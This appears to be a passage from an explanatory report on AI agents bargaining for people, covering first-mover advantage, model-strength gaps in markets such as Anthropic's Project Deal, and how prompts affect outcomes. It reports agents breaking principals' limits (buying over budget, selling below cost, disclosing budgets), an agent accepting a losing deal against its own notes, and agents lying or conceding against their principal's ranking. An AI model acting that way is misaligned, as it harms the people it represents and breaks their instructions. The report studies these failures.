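To separate selling from starting, *Who Should Know What?* ran every negotiation twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer starting. It tested ten models, each against its own copy:

- OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5
- xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7

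The agents bargained over a single unnamed item, and there was always a price that would benefit both sides. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew its own price limit and that both limits lay between 20 and 100. At the middle level, the researchers also told the agents that such a price existed. At full disclosure, both agents saw both limits. The talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the agent sending the last message could only accept or reject.

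When the negotiation is limited to two messages, the first agent makes one offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. These average to about 49%, so the advantage came from making the offer rather than from selling. The gap was smaller at the middle level of disclosure, where sellers got 68.8% when they made the offer and 27.4% when they received it. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit has to be more careful, because asking for too much could lose the deal.

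For GPT-5.1, longer talks reduced the advantage of going first. With six messages and full disclosure, its sellers got 74.5% of the gains when they started and 32.6% when they responded. Grok 4.7 kept most of the advantage, with sellers getting 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they responded, which would put the bicycle's price at $99.48 or $66.96. Each of these averages comes from at most 15 negotiations, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

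This seems to conflict with *AgenticPay*, where models did better as sellers even though the buyers wrote first. One possible reason is that the item here had no name, description or listed price, so any advantage models get from sales talk or a posted price would be much weaker.

Knowing the other side's limit was most useful to the agent making the offer. In two-message negotiations where the seller went first, sellers gained more when they knew both limits than when they knew only that a deal was possible. This held for all ten models. When the buyer went first and only the seller was given this information, sellers did no better or did worse with nine of the ten models.

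### What the balance scores mean in dollars

The study reports its bargaining results as balance scores. The larger share of the gains is (1 + √(1 − score)) / 2, so a score of 0.24 means that one side gets about 94%. The bicycle would then cost $97.44 if the seller has the larger share, or $62.56 if the buyer does.

The scores below are averages over the deals that agents struck under full disclosure, so the prices are only typical ones:

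| Model | Messages | Balance score | Price if the seller gets more | Price if the buyer gets more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 0.24 | $97.44 | $62.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 0.92 | $85.66 | $74.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 0.06 | $99.39 | $60.61 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | 0.83 | $88.25 | $71.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0.02 | $99.80 | $60.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 0.83 | $88.25 | $71.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 0.17 | $98.22 | $61.78 |

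With a single offer, in all three models' deals that the table shows at that length, one side got most of the gains. With six messages, the same models split the gains much more evenly, though a score of 0.92 can still mean a split of about 64 to 36.

In six-message talks, full disclosure raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, counting failed negotiations as zero. Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its deals became much less equal, with the score among completed deals falling from 0.89 to 0.17. In nearly all of these talks, one of the copies offered a nearly even split at some point, but they settled on something else.

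When the gains were large, full disclosure lowered the scores of all four GPT models at every message limit. When the two sides' price limits were close together, pairs of different models did better with full disclosure. Exact numbers probably help agents find a narrow range of acceptable prices, and when the range is wide, an agent can also use them to see how much more it could demand.

### Swapping goods, auctions and a mediator

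When agents swap goods instead of agreeing on a price, their bargaining can also change the size of the gains. *Who Should Know What?* tested this in 90 small markets. In one, with the goods renamed, agent A has three loaves of bread and one cheese, and agent B has one loaf and three cheeses. A values a loaf at 5 and a cheese at 95. B values a loaf at 55 and a cheese at 45.

If they swap all three loaves for all three cheeses, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300. If B instead demands all three loaves for one cheese, A gains 80 and B gains 120, for a total of 200. The study calls this kind of counteroffer "extractive", because B gains more by making the total smaller. It isn't necessarily unfair, because in this case it also makes the division more equal. Without money, A has no simple way to compensate B for agreeing to the larger swap.

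Full disclosure led several models to make more of these counteroffers. GPT-6 Sol's total gains were 97.7% of the maximum when the agents knew only which good the other side preferred, but 90.8% when they knew the other side's exact values. In markets where agent B had more to gain from this tactic, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, but A's fell by 22.5. Other models used the information to find better swaps. Claude Sonnet 5's total rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both sides were better off. With ten kinds of goods, when good swaps were harder to find, full disclosure raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

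Results were worse in the auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. When agents knew everyone's exact limits instead of only how they ranked, the total gains fell for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's total dropped from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's dropped even further, from 97.4% to 62.1%.

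In the bicycle example, the seller knows that the buyer would pay $100 and asks for $90, while the buyer knows that the seller would accept $60 and bids $70. The sale fails because neither can make a second offer, even though both would have accepted $80. All six combinations of different models that the researchers tried also lost gains under full disclosure, so using copies of one model didn't cause the problem.

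The researchers also added a mediator to the swaps. A third copy of the model proposed a deal, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. They tested this with four models, in markets where agent B had more to gain from extractive counteroffers. Mediators that knew everyone's exact values came close to the maximum total gains, while the same information made direct talks worse. With less information, mediators did worse than direct talks, because agents can learn what the other side wants by talking to each other.

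These mediators had instructions to make the total gains as large as possible, not to divide them evenly. In the bread and cheese example, such a mediator would propose the full swap, which leaves A with nine times as much as B. B would still do better to accept than to refuse.

### Do even splits come from strategy or habit?

The instructions in *Who Should Know What?* explicitly ruled out any extra reward for agreement, equality or fairness. If the models had learned a strong habit from people of sharing equally, we would expect them to do so even when one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol showed almost no sign of this habit.

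The agents' behavior in the six-message talks looks more like habit. The agent that starts also makes the last possible offer, in the fifth message, and waiting doesn't shrink the gains. If the other agent cares only about money, it should accept a very small gain at that point, since the alternative is zero. The starter can therefore hold out for almost everything, as it could with one offer, so the extra messages shouldn't change the split between perfectly strategic agents.

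Grok 4.7's results were close to this prediction, Claude Opus 5.5's were far from it, and GPT-5.1's were in between. Under full disclosure, the GPT-5.1 agent that started the talks made a final offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 talks, and it seems to have been using the deadline, since in 13 of those 17 it demanded more than it had before.

Claude Opus 5.5's even splits could still be strategic if each copy predicted that the other would refuse a very unequal offer, even when accepting would leave it better off. The experiment can't distinguish that prediction from a preference for equal shares. The researchers also ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and with more reasoning the models might recognize the value of the last offer more often.

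In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the buyer seems to have agreed to a losing price out of habit. The seller could accept no less than 35, and the buyer could pay no more than 41.4. The seller asked for 70, and the buyer offered 32 and suggested looking for "a fair middle ground". The seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted, although it wrote in its private notes that it should refuse. The buyer would have lost 13.6, but a safeguard in the experiment blocked the deal.

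Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price 13 times in 270 negotiations, and in 11 of those cases its notes recommended refusing. The answer format put the decision first and the reasoning last, so the agent may have worked out that it was losing money only after it had decided to accept. These cases are therefore weak evidence for a habit of compromise.

An agent can aim for the midpoint between the two latest offers when it doesn't know the other side's limit and so can't aim for the midpoint between the two limits. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a laptop seller whose limit is $900 asks $1,400, and a buyer whose limit is $1,200 offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer offers the midpoint, $1,050, and the seller accepts. That price also happens to be halfway between their limits, so they split the gains equally.

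The split would not have been equal if one side had started from a more extreme position. Suppose the bicycle's buyer opens at $40 and the agents meet halfway between their opening offers. The price is $80 if the seller opens at $120, but $95 if the seller opens at $150. Meeting in the middle can therefore split the gains evenly between two moderate bargainers but very unevenly when the seller opens high. This may be part of the difference between DeepSeek-V3, which had the lowest average opening as a seller, and o3, which had the highest.

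How a model bargains also depends heavily on its training. Bergemann and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate negotiations between copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1. When Qwen3-8B acted as a seller against GPT-4.1, this training raised its share of the gains from 32.5% to 60.6% and lowered its deal rate from 80% to about 70%. They then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward that treated walking away as no better than accepting a losing deal, and its share fell back to 31.7%. Developers who want their agents to win more for their principals could probably use similar training to remove a tendency to split gains evenly.

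Instructions seem to matter less than the choice of model. The five models in the tournament received the same advice about aggressive openings and still opened at very different prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than instructions did.

DeepSeek-V3's even split is not the result of good strategy on both sides, because either principal would gain by switching to o3. A buyer who switched would raise their share from 48.5% to 61.8%, and a seller who switched would raise theirs from 51.5% to 77.5%. Among the five models, o3 was the seller's best choice against every buyer, even after counting failed deals, and the buyer's best choice against an o3 seller is also o3. If both principals can choose freely, they end up with two copies of o3, and the seller gets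 about two thirds of the gains.

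## How much does the side with the weaker model lose?

In an office market with real goods, where the average item cost $20, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got about $2.70 less for each item they sold and paid about $2.50 more for each item they bought. They also made about two fewer deals each, but in a survey afterwards they rated their deals no less fair than other people rated theirs. Simulated negotiations between more unequal models have produced much larger losses.

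### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the market, which the company ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat program without asking the employees for approval. The employees then brought in and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

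Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged goods in only one market, an all-Opus one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered the survey.

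Each mixed market had a separate lottery, so many people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions. Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. The p-value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
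|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The two price estimates compare sales of the same item, because average prices would mostly reflect which goods each model happened to trade. Anthropic used the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets to estimate how much an item's price changed with the seller's model and with the buyer's model, after allowing for differences between the markets. For example, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Opus had asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through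 Opus and $38 through Haiku.

Anthropic compares the average losses with a median price of $12, which makes them look like a fifth of the price or more. The mean price of $20.05 is a better comparison because a few expensive items raise the average losses. Measured that way, the loss is 12% or 13%. An average participant made nearly three sales and three purchases per market, so a Haiku user would have lost roughly $15 over the week through worse prices alone. The loss as a share of the gains from trade must be larger than 13%, because the gains are only part of the price. For example, if a $20 item creates $8 of gains, a $2.68 loss is a third of them.

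### What the item comparison leaves out

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents' actions determined which items sold and to whom. Suppose a seller will accept $60 for a bicycle, and one buyer is willing to pay $100 and another $70. If Opus finds the first buyer and Haiku finds the second, Opus will get a better price even if both models haggle equally well. The seller with Haiku is still worse off, but because Haiku searched poorly rather than bargained poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may be too high because the models can end up with different buyers.

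The comparison also leaves out items that Haiku failed to sell. A seller who misses a sale that would have gained them $20 loses more than one who sells for $2.68 too little, but the price figures include only the second loss.

The estimate of two extra deals avoids this problem because it includes everyone in the mixed markets, whether or not they traded. The average market had fewer than six deals per person, so a difference of two is large and may well have hurt Haiku users more than the prices did. But a buyer who takes one person's snowboard may not need another's, so some of Opus's extra deals probably replaced deals that Haiku users would have made. Giving everyone Opus would therefore not have added two deals per person.

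### The losers didn't notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 each meant unfair to one side. The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.2 points on another seven-point scale, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

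Participants also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who'd had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.345); 20 of the 28 would have had to rank their Opus market higher. With so few people, the result doesn't rule out a modest preference for Opus.

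The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, but an average near 4 can include some deals that were unfair to the buyer and others that were unfair to the seller. Still, these participants had an unusually good chance of spotting a bad deal. Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets before they answered, while an ordinary customer would see only one result.

Competition between agent providers, like competition between Galbraith's chain stores, depends on dissatisfied customers leaving. But a principal sees the price their agent agreed, not the price a better agent would have got. A provider with a weak agent could therefore keep its customers for years if the agent is cheap and pleasant to use. In the same survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they'd had, so people may buy a service whose quality they can't judge.

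Large firms can more easily find out which agent is best. A company that buys parts from hundreds of suppliers can split its negotiations evenly between two models and compare the prices, much as Anthropic did. A household that buys a car every ten years makes too few purchases to do this. The principals who already bargain most often may therefore also be the ones who know which agent to use.

### What happens when the models are further apart?

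Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were both recent models from one company. *The Automated but Risky Game* compared nine models that differed much more, from OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model both bought from and sold to every model, including itself. They negotiated over 50 real products, drawn from a set of vehicles, electronic devices and properties.

Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated using GPT-4o. They told the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could within a budget. It made the first offer, and the two could then negotiate for up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran each negotiation with five different budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the agents should always have walked away.

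To measure the cost of an unequal match, the researchers took 39 cases in which seven pairings had all reached a deal, and used two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail price | Average payment compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
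| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

A weak agent seems to hurt buyers little because they have little to lose. Even a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got only 6.1% off the retail price against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, and buyers rarely pay more than retail. A GPT-3.5 buyer lost half of that discount. A weak seller could lose much more, since the price can fall to the wholesale cost. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the last column, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases.

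The seller's profit also falls by a larger percentage than the price, because the seller still has to cover the cost of the goods. The researchers write that the GPT-3.5 seller "earns 14.13% less", but this is the fall in the price. If the bicycle's price fell by that percentage, from $80 to about $68.70, the seller's gain would fall by more than half, from $20 to $8.70. Across all its negotiations as a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-3.5 closed many deals at very thin margins.

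The paper treats the baseline as fair because the two agents are equally capable. But the tournament of five models showed that deals between copies of the same model often favor the seller. These figures therefore measure the extra loss from having a weaker agent than the other side, which comes on top of any loss from being the buyer.

Researchers tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The researchers worry about shoppers who bargain using a small model on a phone against a merchant's large model in a data center.

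### Agents that break their principal's limits

Some agents didn't just get a poor price. They bought things their principals couldn't afford, or sold things for less than they had cost.

| Model | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
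| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The three weakest bargainers broke their limits most often. Among the others, bargaining skill was less closely tied to staying within budget. o3 got the best prices of all nine models in both roles, but it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

These mistakes affected principals with little money, since no agent went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. When principals had plenty of money, some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did this.

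Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. The researchers suggest that agents bargain less hard when they have money to spare, which may be part of the reason. But some of the pattern is built into the experiment, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a deal within budget.

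### Does the gap close as models improve?

*PieArena* tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, on three cases from a business school's negotiation course. In one, a recruiter and a job candidate settle seven issues, including salary and start date. The other two are a licensing deal for a health product and a negotiation over the price of clearing storm debris. The models played every case against each other in both roles.

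The researchers also repeated the tournament with a planning aid for every agent. Before each message, the agent privately summarized the offers so far, guessed what the other side cared about, and planned its next move. Here are the average shares of the gains for eight of the models:

| Model | Share without the aid | Share with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 55.7% |
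| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 42.8% |
| Grok 3 mini | 44.9% | 51.4% |
| o4-mini | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 40.3% | 46.8% |

The newer GPT-5.2 did clearly worse than GPT-5, so principals can't assume that the latest model will get them the best deal.

With the aid, the distance between the best and worst of the 13 models grew from 18 points to 23. Grok 3 mini and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gained more than six points each, but o4-mini and GPT-4.1 fell further behind. The researchers still conclude that the aid narrows the gaps between models, since it helped several weak ones catch up. The evidence for the aid is stronger when a model negotiates with its own copy over a job offer. There it helped six models find significantly better deals for the two sides together, though a larger total doesn't necessarily help the weaker side keep its share.

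Lying explains little of the gap. Judging by the job and licensing cases, an agent that always lied would have got only about three points more than one that never lied. Only Grok 3 mini, whose rate of lying was 6%, came close to either extreme.

*PieArena* also gives a rough idea of whether a weak agent is better than none. Business students who sold a property to GPT-5 got 39.7% of the gains, about the same as ERNIE 4.5 averaged against the other models. In the seven-issue job case, students coached on that kind of negotiation got 53.8% against GPT-5 with the planning aid, a statistical tie. Because the cases and opponents differ, these results only suggest that someone with training might do as well alone as with one of the weakest agents.

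*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a fixed program instead of another model. The program has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it concedes according to a formula. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Every model tested therefore faced the same opponent in the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no possible deal.

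Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so they look about equally good on deal rate alone. Their shares of the gains, counting failed talks as zero, ranged from 52.2% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. If each of these two models sold the bicycle and got its usual share, Doubao's principal would receive about $81 and Claude's about $88. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got 66.0%, slightly less than its predecessor.

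The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, got 18.9%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer got twice as much. Models have improved since then, and the leading ones are much closer to each other than to GPT-4o-mini. Models have also become better at respecting limits. None of the 13 broke a price limit or seriously broke another rule in more than about 2% of negotiations, and they almost never agreed to a deal when none was possible.

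Better information did little for the weakest model. Zhang and colleagues told some models the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance, then compared the models' results with those of a near-optimal strategy they had calculated for this opponent. The information closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 2% of a much larger gap for GPT-4o-mini. A principal therefore gains little from equal information, or even from a large advantage in information, if its agent can't use it.

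These results don't show a clear trend. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that negotiation scores can depend on the choice of models and the set-up, which makes separate studies hard to compare. A high score against a fixed program also doesn't mean a model will get a high share against another agent. All models can get better at beating the program, but when two agents divide the gains from a deal, one side's share can rise only if the other's falls, so a model that improves as fast as its rivals keeps the same share.

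### Would cheap access to good models solve the problem?

If the best agents cost almost nothing, nobody would need to settle for a weak one. The TERMS-Bench results offer some evidence that strong agents can be widely available. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came second with 68.6% of the gains, and Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B came fourth with 64.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5. Anyone can download both models. In June 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI tests, ranked GLM-5.1 first among 15 models on a related measure, the average gain per negotiation. A household may soon be able to match a corporation's agent at little cost, if it can't already.

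But the remaining differences add up for anyone who bargains often. TERMS-Bench includes a test in which the agent runs a small business for 50 periods. It starts with $100, buys from suppliers, and pays operating costs each period. Five of the seven models ended with between $380 and $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini ended with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Grok 4.20 ended with $110, although its share in single negotiations was almost the same as that of GPT-5.5, one of the five. With only four sessions per model, some of that difference could be luck. The differences also grew when the researchers made the goods more realistic by using price histories from Amazon, as the stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse.

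A bigger problem is that cheap access only helps people who pick a good agent. Participants in Project Deal paid nothing for either model and still had no clear sense of which had served them better. Price and novelty are poor guides, since a free model can beat an expensive one and a new model can do worse than the one it replaced. Published tests would help, but the right choice also depends on what the agent has to negotiate. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the 13 models in the job and licensing cases but eleventh when the only issue was the price of clearing storm debris.

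## If both sides use the same model, do money, data and instructions still matter?

Money, data and instructions still matter when both sides use the same model, though researchers disagree about instructions. In one experiment where agents bargained over used cars, knowing who wrote an agent's instructions could predict 73% of the variation in results. In two markets that Anthropic ran, instructions made little difference. A household can copy a company's instructions more easily than it can match the company's customer records or list of suppliers, which give the company data and good alternatives to a deal.

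### One car, many authors

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write the instructions, or *prompt*, for an agent that would haggle over a used car. The car was always a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. If the talks failed, neither side gained anything.

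Each participant wrote prompts for both buying and selling. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, and participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting it. They also saw examples of good and bad prompts. According to Bronevetsky's notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a bad prompt only sets strict limits, such as a maximum price, while a good one describes a strategy and an overall goal.

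Everyone had the same car, outside options and goal, so results could differ only because of the prompts or because a language model doesn't respond the same way every time. The identity of the people who wrote the prompts predicted 73% of the variation. The wording of the prompts, which the researchers converted into numbers, predicted 63%. The participants' measured characteristics predicted about 17%, and the most useful were demographics, negotiating experience and behavior in other games. These percentages overlap because a person's traits can affect the price only through the prompt.

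Negotiations between agents showed the opposite gender gap from negotiations between people acting for themselves, even though no agent knew its principal's gender. The agents therefore weren't simply reproducing their principals' own bargaining. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to do what you want "machine fluency". This ability may not match a person's own skill at haggling.

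When people negotiated over the same car themselves, the most common result was an even split. Ellmo (2026), a company blog whose description matches this experiment, reports that people split the gains evenly about 35% of the time and their agents only 14%. It also reports that the spread of results was 16.5% higher for agents. Imas and colleagues describe the difference in spread more cautiously, but in both accounts, using agents didn't make the results more alike.

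The 73% is a share of the variation, so it doesn't measure how much money a better prompt was worth. It could be the same whether that was $50 or $1,000, as long as the effect of chance scaled in proportion. The stakes for participants were also small. Their bonus was a thousandth of their average gain in the two roles, so splitting every deal evenly earned $2 and taking everything earned $4. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how hard people tried. A company with millions of dollars at stake would try much harder than most of its customers.

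### Warm agents and dominant agents

The MIT competition also tested prompts, with many more negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people entered. Their agents bargained over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. Only price mattered in the chair negotiation, but in the other two, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

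According to MIT Sloan's account of the competition, many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best. To check, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
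| Deal rate | Higher | No significant effect |
| Value claimed, chair | Higher | Higher |
| Value created, rental and job | Higher | No significant effect |
| Own points when a deal was struck, rental and job | Lower | Higher |
| Value created when a deal was struck, rental and job | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, even though they got worse terms in the rental and job deals. Dominant agents got better terms. Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominant agents more often failed to reach a deal, which fits their longer conversations, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they got better terms.

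In this invented example, a warm agent and a dominant agent both earn the bicycle's seller more than an ordinary agent does. The ordinary agent closes 80% of possible deals and gains $20 on each, an average of $16 per negotiation. The warm agent closes 95% and gains $18 on each, an average of $17.10. The dominant agent closes 75% and gains $24 on each, an average of $18. The seller does about equally well with the warm or the dominant agent, but the buyer gains $22 from a deal with the warm agent and $16 from a deal with the dominant one.

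The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Warm agents asked more questions, and agents that asked more questions tended to reach more deals and create more value. Some entrants also used techniques that no human negotiator needs, such as telling the agent to reason step by step or to conceal its strategy. Knowing these techniques is part of machine fluency, which a company can hire for.

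### Anthropic's book market

Anthropic's results from Project Deal, the office market where some employees had a weaker model, suggest the opposite. Claude turned each person's interview into custom instructions for their agent, but these had little effect on whether an item sold or at what price, according to Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works*.

Anthropic followed this with Project Swap, a more controlled market whose results it published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and struck deals on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

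Each participant also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste. On average, the agent agreed with the participant about which book was better in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it probably is, but an agent choosing between two of those books would still pick the wrong one about two times in five.

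Better bargaining can't fix that, because a skilled agent that misunderstands its principal's taste will still bargain hard for the wrong book. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent that had seen years of someone's purchases would presumably have done better than one that had talked to them for five minutes. Two principals with identical agents can therefore get unequal results because one has told their agent more.

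Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected outcomes more than the instructions did, but the instructions still had some effect. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the *Financial Times* in reporting that agents told to be tough and show no mercy did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took a book their principal had ranked lower so that every agent could get one.

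Giving way made sense in an event where everyone was supposed to get a book. In a house purchase, it would cost the agent's principal money, and the other side would have no reason to give way in return. A small advantage for toughness could also matter more in a market with prices, where a seller can keep asking for a little more, than in a swap, where an agent can only ask for a different book.

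### Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments gave people different amounts of control over their agents. Participants in the car experiment wrote their own strategies, and some were much better than others. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed participants and Anthropic set the prompts, so even people who didn't know how to instruct an agent got competent instructions. An interview like this may be the easiest way to reduce inequality in machine fluency, but it doesn't help people who give poor answers, such as a seller who names too low a price for a bicycle because they don't know what it's worth.

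There is no general answer to whether the model or the instructions matter more, because the result also depends on which models and instructions researchers compare. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that some studies vary the principal who writes the prompt, others the prompt itself, and others the company that provides the model. Including a very weak model will make the choice of model look important, and a very bad prompt will do the same for the choice of prompt.

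If both sides get a better model, much of the advantage cancels out. In the tournament of five models, a seller who switched from DeepSeek-V3 to o3 gained 26 percentage points when the buyer kept DeepSeek-V3, but only 16 when the buyer switched too. This may explain why Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the outcome, which seems to contradict Anthropic's Project Deal. Project Deal measured what happened when only some people had the better model.

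Project Deal may also have been too small to detect the effect of tough instructions. It was only just large enough to show that the better model got better prices, so it would probably have missed a smaller effect. Project Swap was re-run many times, so this explanation fits it less well, but toughness did help a little there.

Finally, the MIT results suggest that tough instructions can get better terms but also lose deals. The average result will then show little effect, even if the instructions change individual deals a lot. The principals on the other side would notice the difference, because a dominant agent leaves them less in each deal it makes.

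The results suggest that instructions matter a lot when people write them without help, and less when the model gathers the information and plans the strategy. Bronevetsky's notes include a similar prediction, that agents trained specifically to negotiate will depend less on how a principal phrases instructions. If so, good prompt writers will have less of an advantage. But training can't give two principals the same goals, and according to the notes, results could vary much more when principals want very different things.

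### How much can practice buy?

A company doesn't need a brilliant prompt writer if it can test many prompts and keep the best. Suppose that, across all the prompts people might write for the bicycle's seller, the average gain is $20. Suppose also that gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3, so about two thirds of prompts gain between $17 and $23. The expected result then depends on how many prompts the seller tries:

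| Prompts tested | Expected gain from the best one | Bicycle price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| 10 | $24.62 | $84.62 |
| 100 | $27.52 | $87.52 |
| 1,000 | $29.72 | $89.72 |

Testing the first ten prompts improves results more than testing the next ninety. This helps households, because an agent could test ten prompts against a copy of itself in a few minutes. A company that tests a thousand still does better, but its results don't improve in proportion to the number of tests.

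The table assumes that the seller can tell which prompt is best, but luck affects every negotiation. If chance alone makes the gain vary with a standard deviation of $10, it takes about 100 negotiations to bring the typical error in a prompt's average down to $1. As with choosing a model, a retailer can run this test on its ordinary sales, while someone selling one bicycle can only run simulations, and a prompt that works in a simulation may fail in a real sale. The organizers of the MIT competition planned for this problem. Entrants practiced by negotiating over a used lamp, but the preliminary round used a scenario they hadn't seen, a negotiation over a table. The organizers also warned them not to tailor their final prompts too closely to the practice scenarios.

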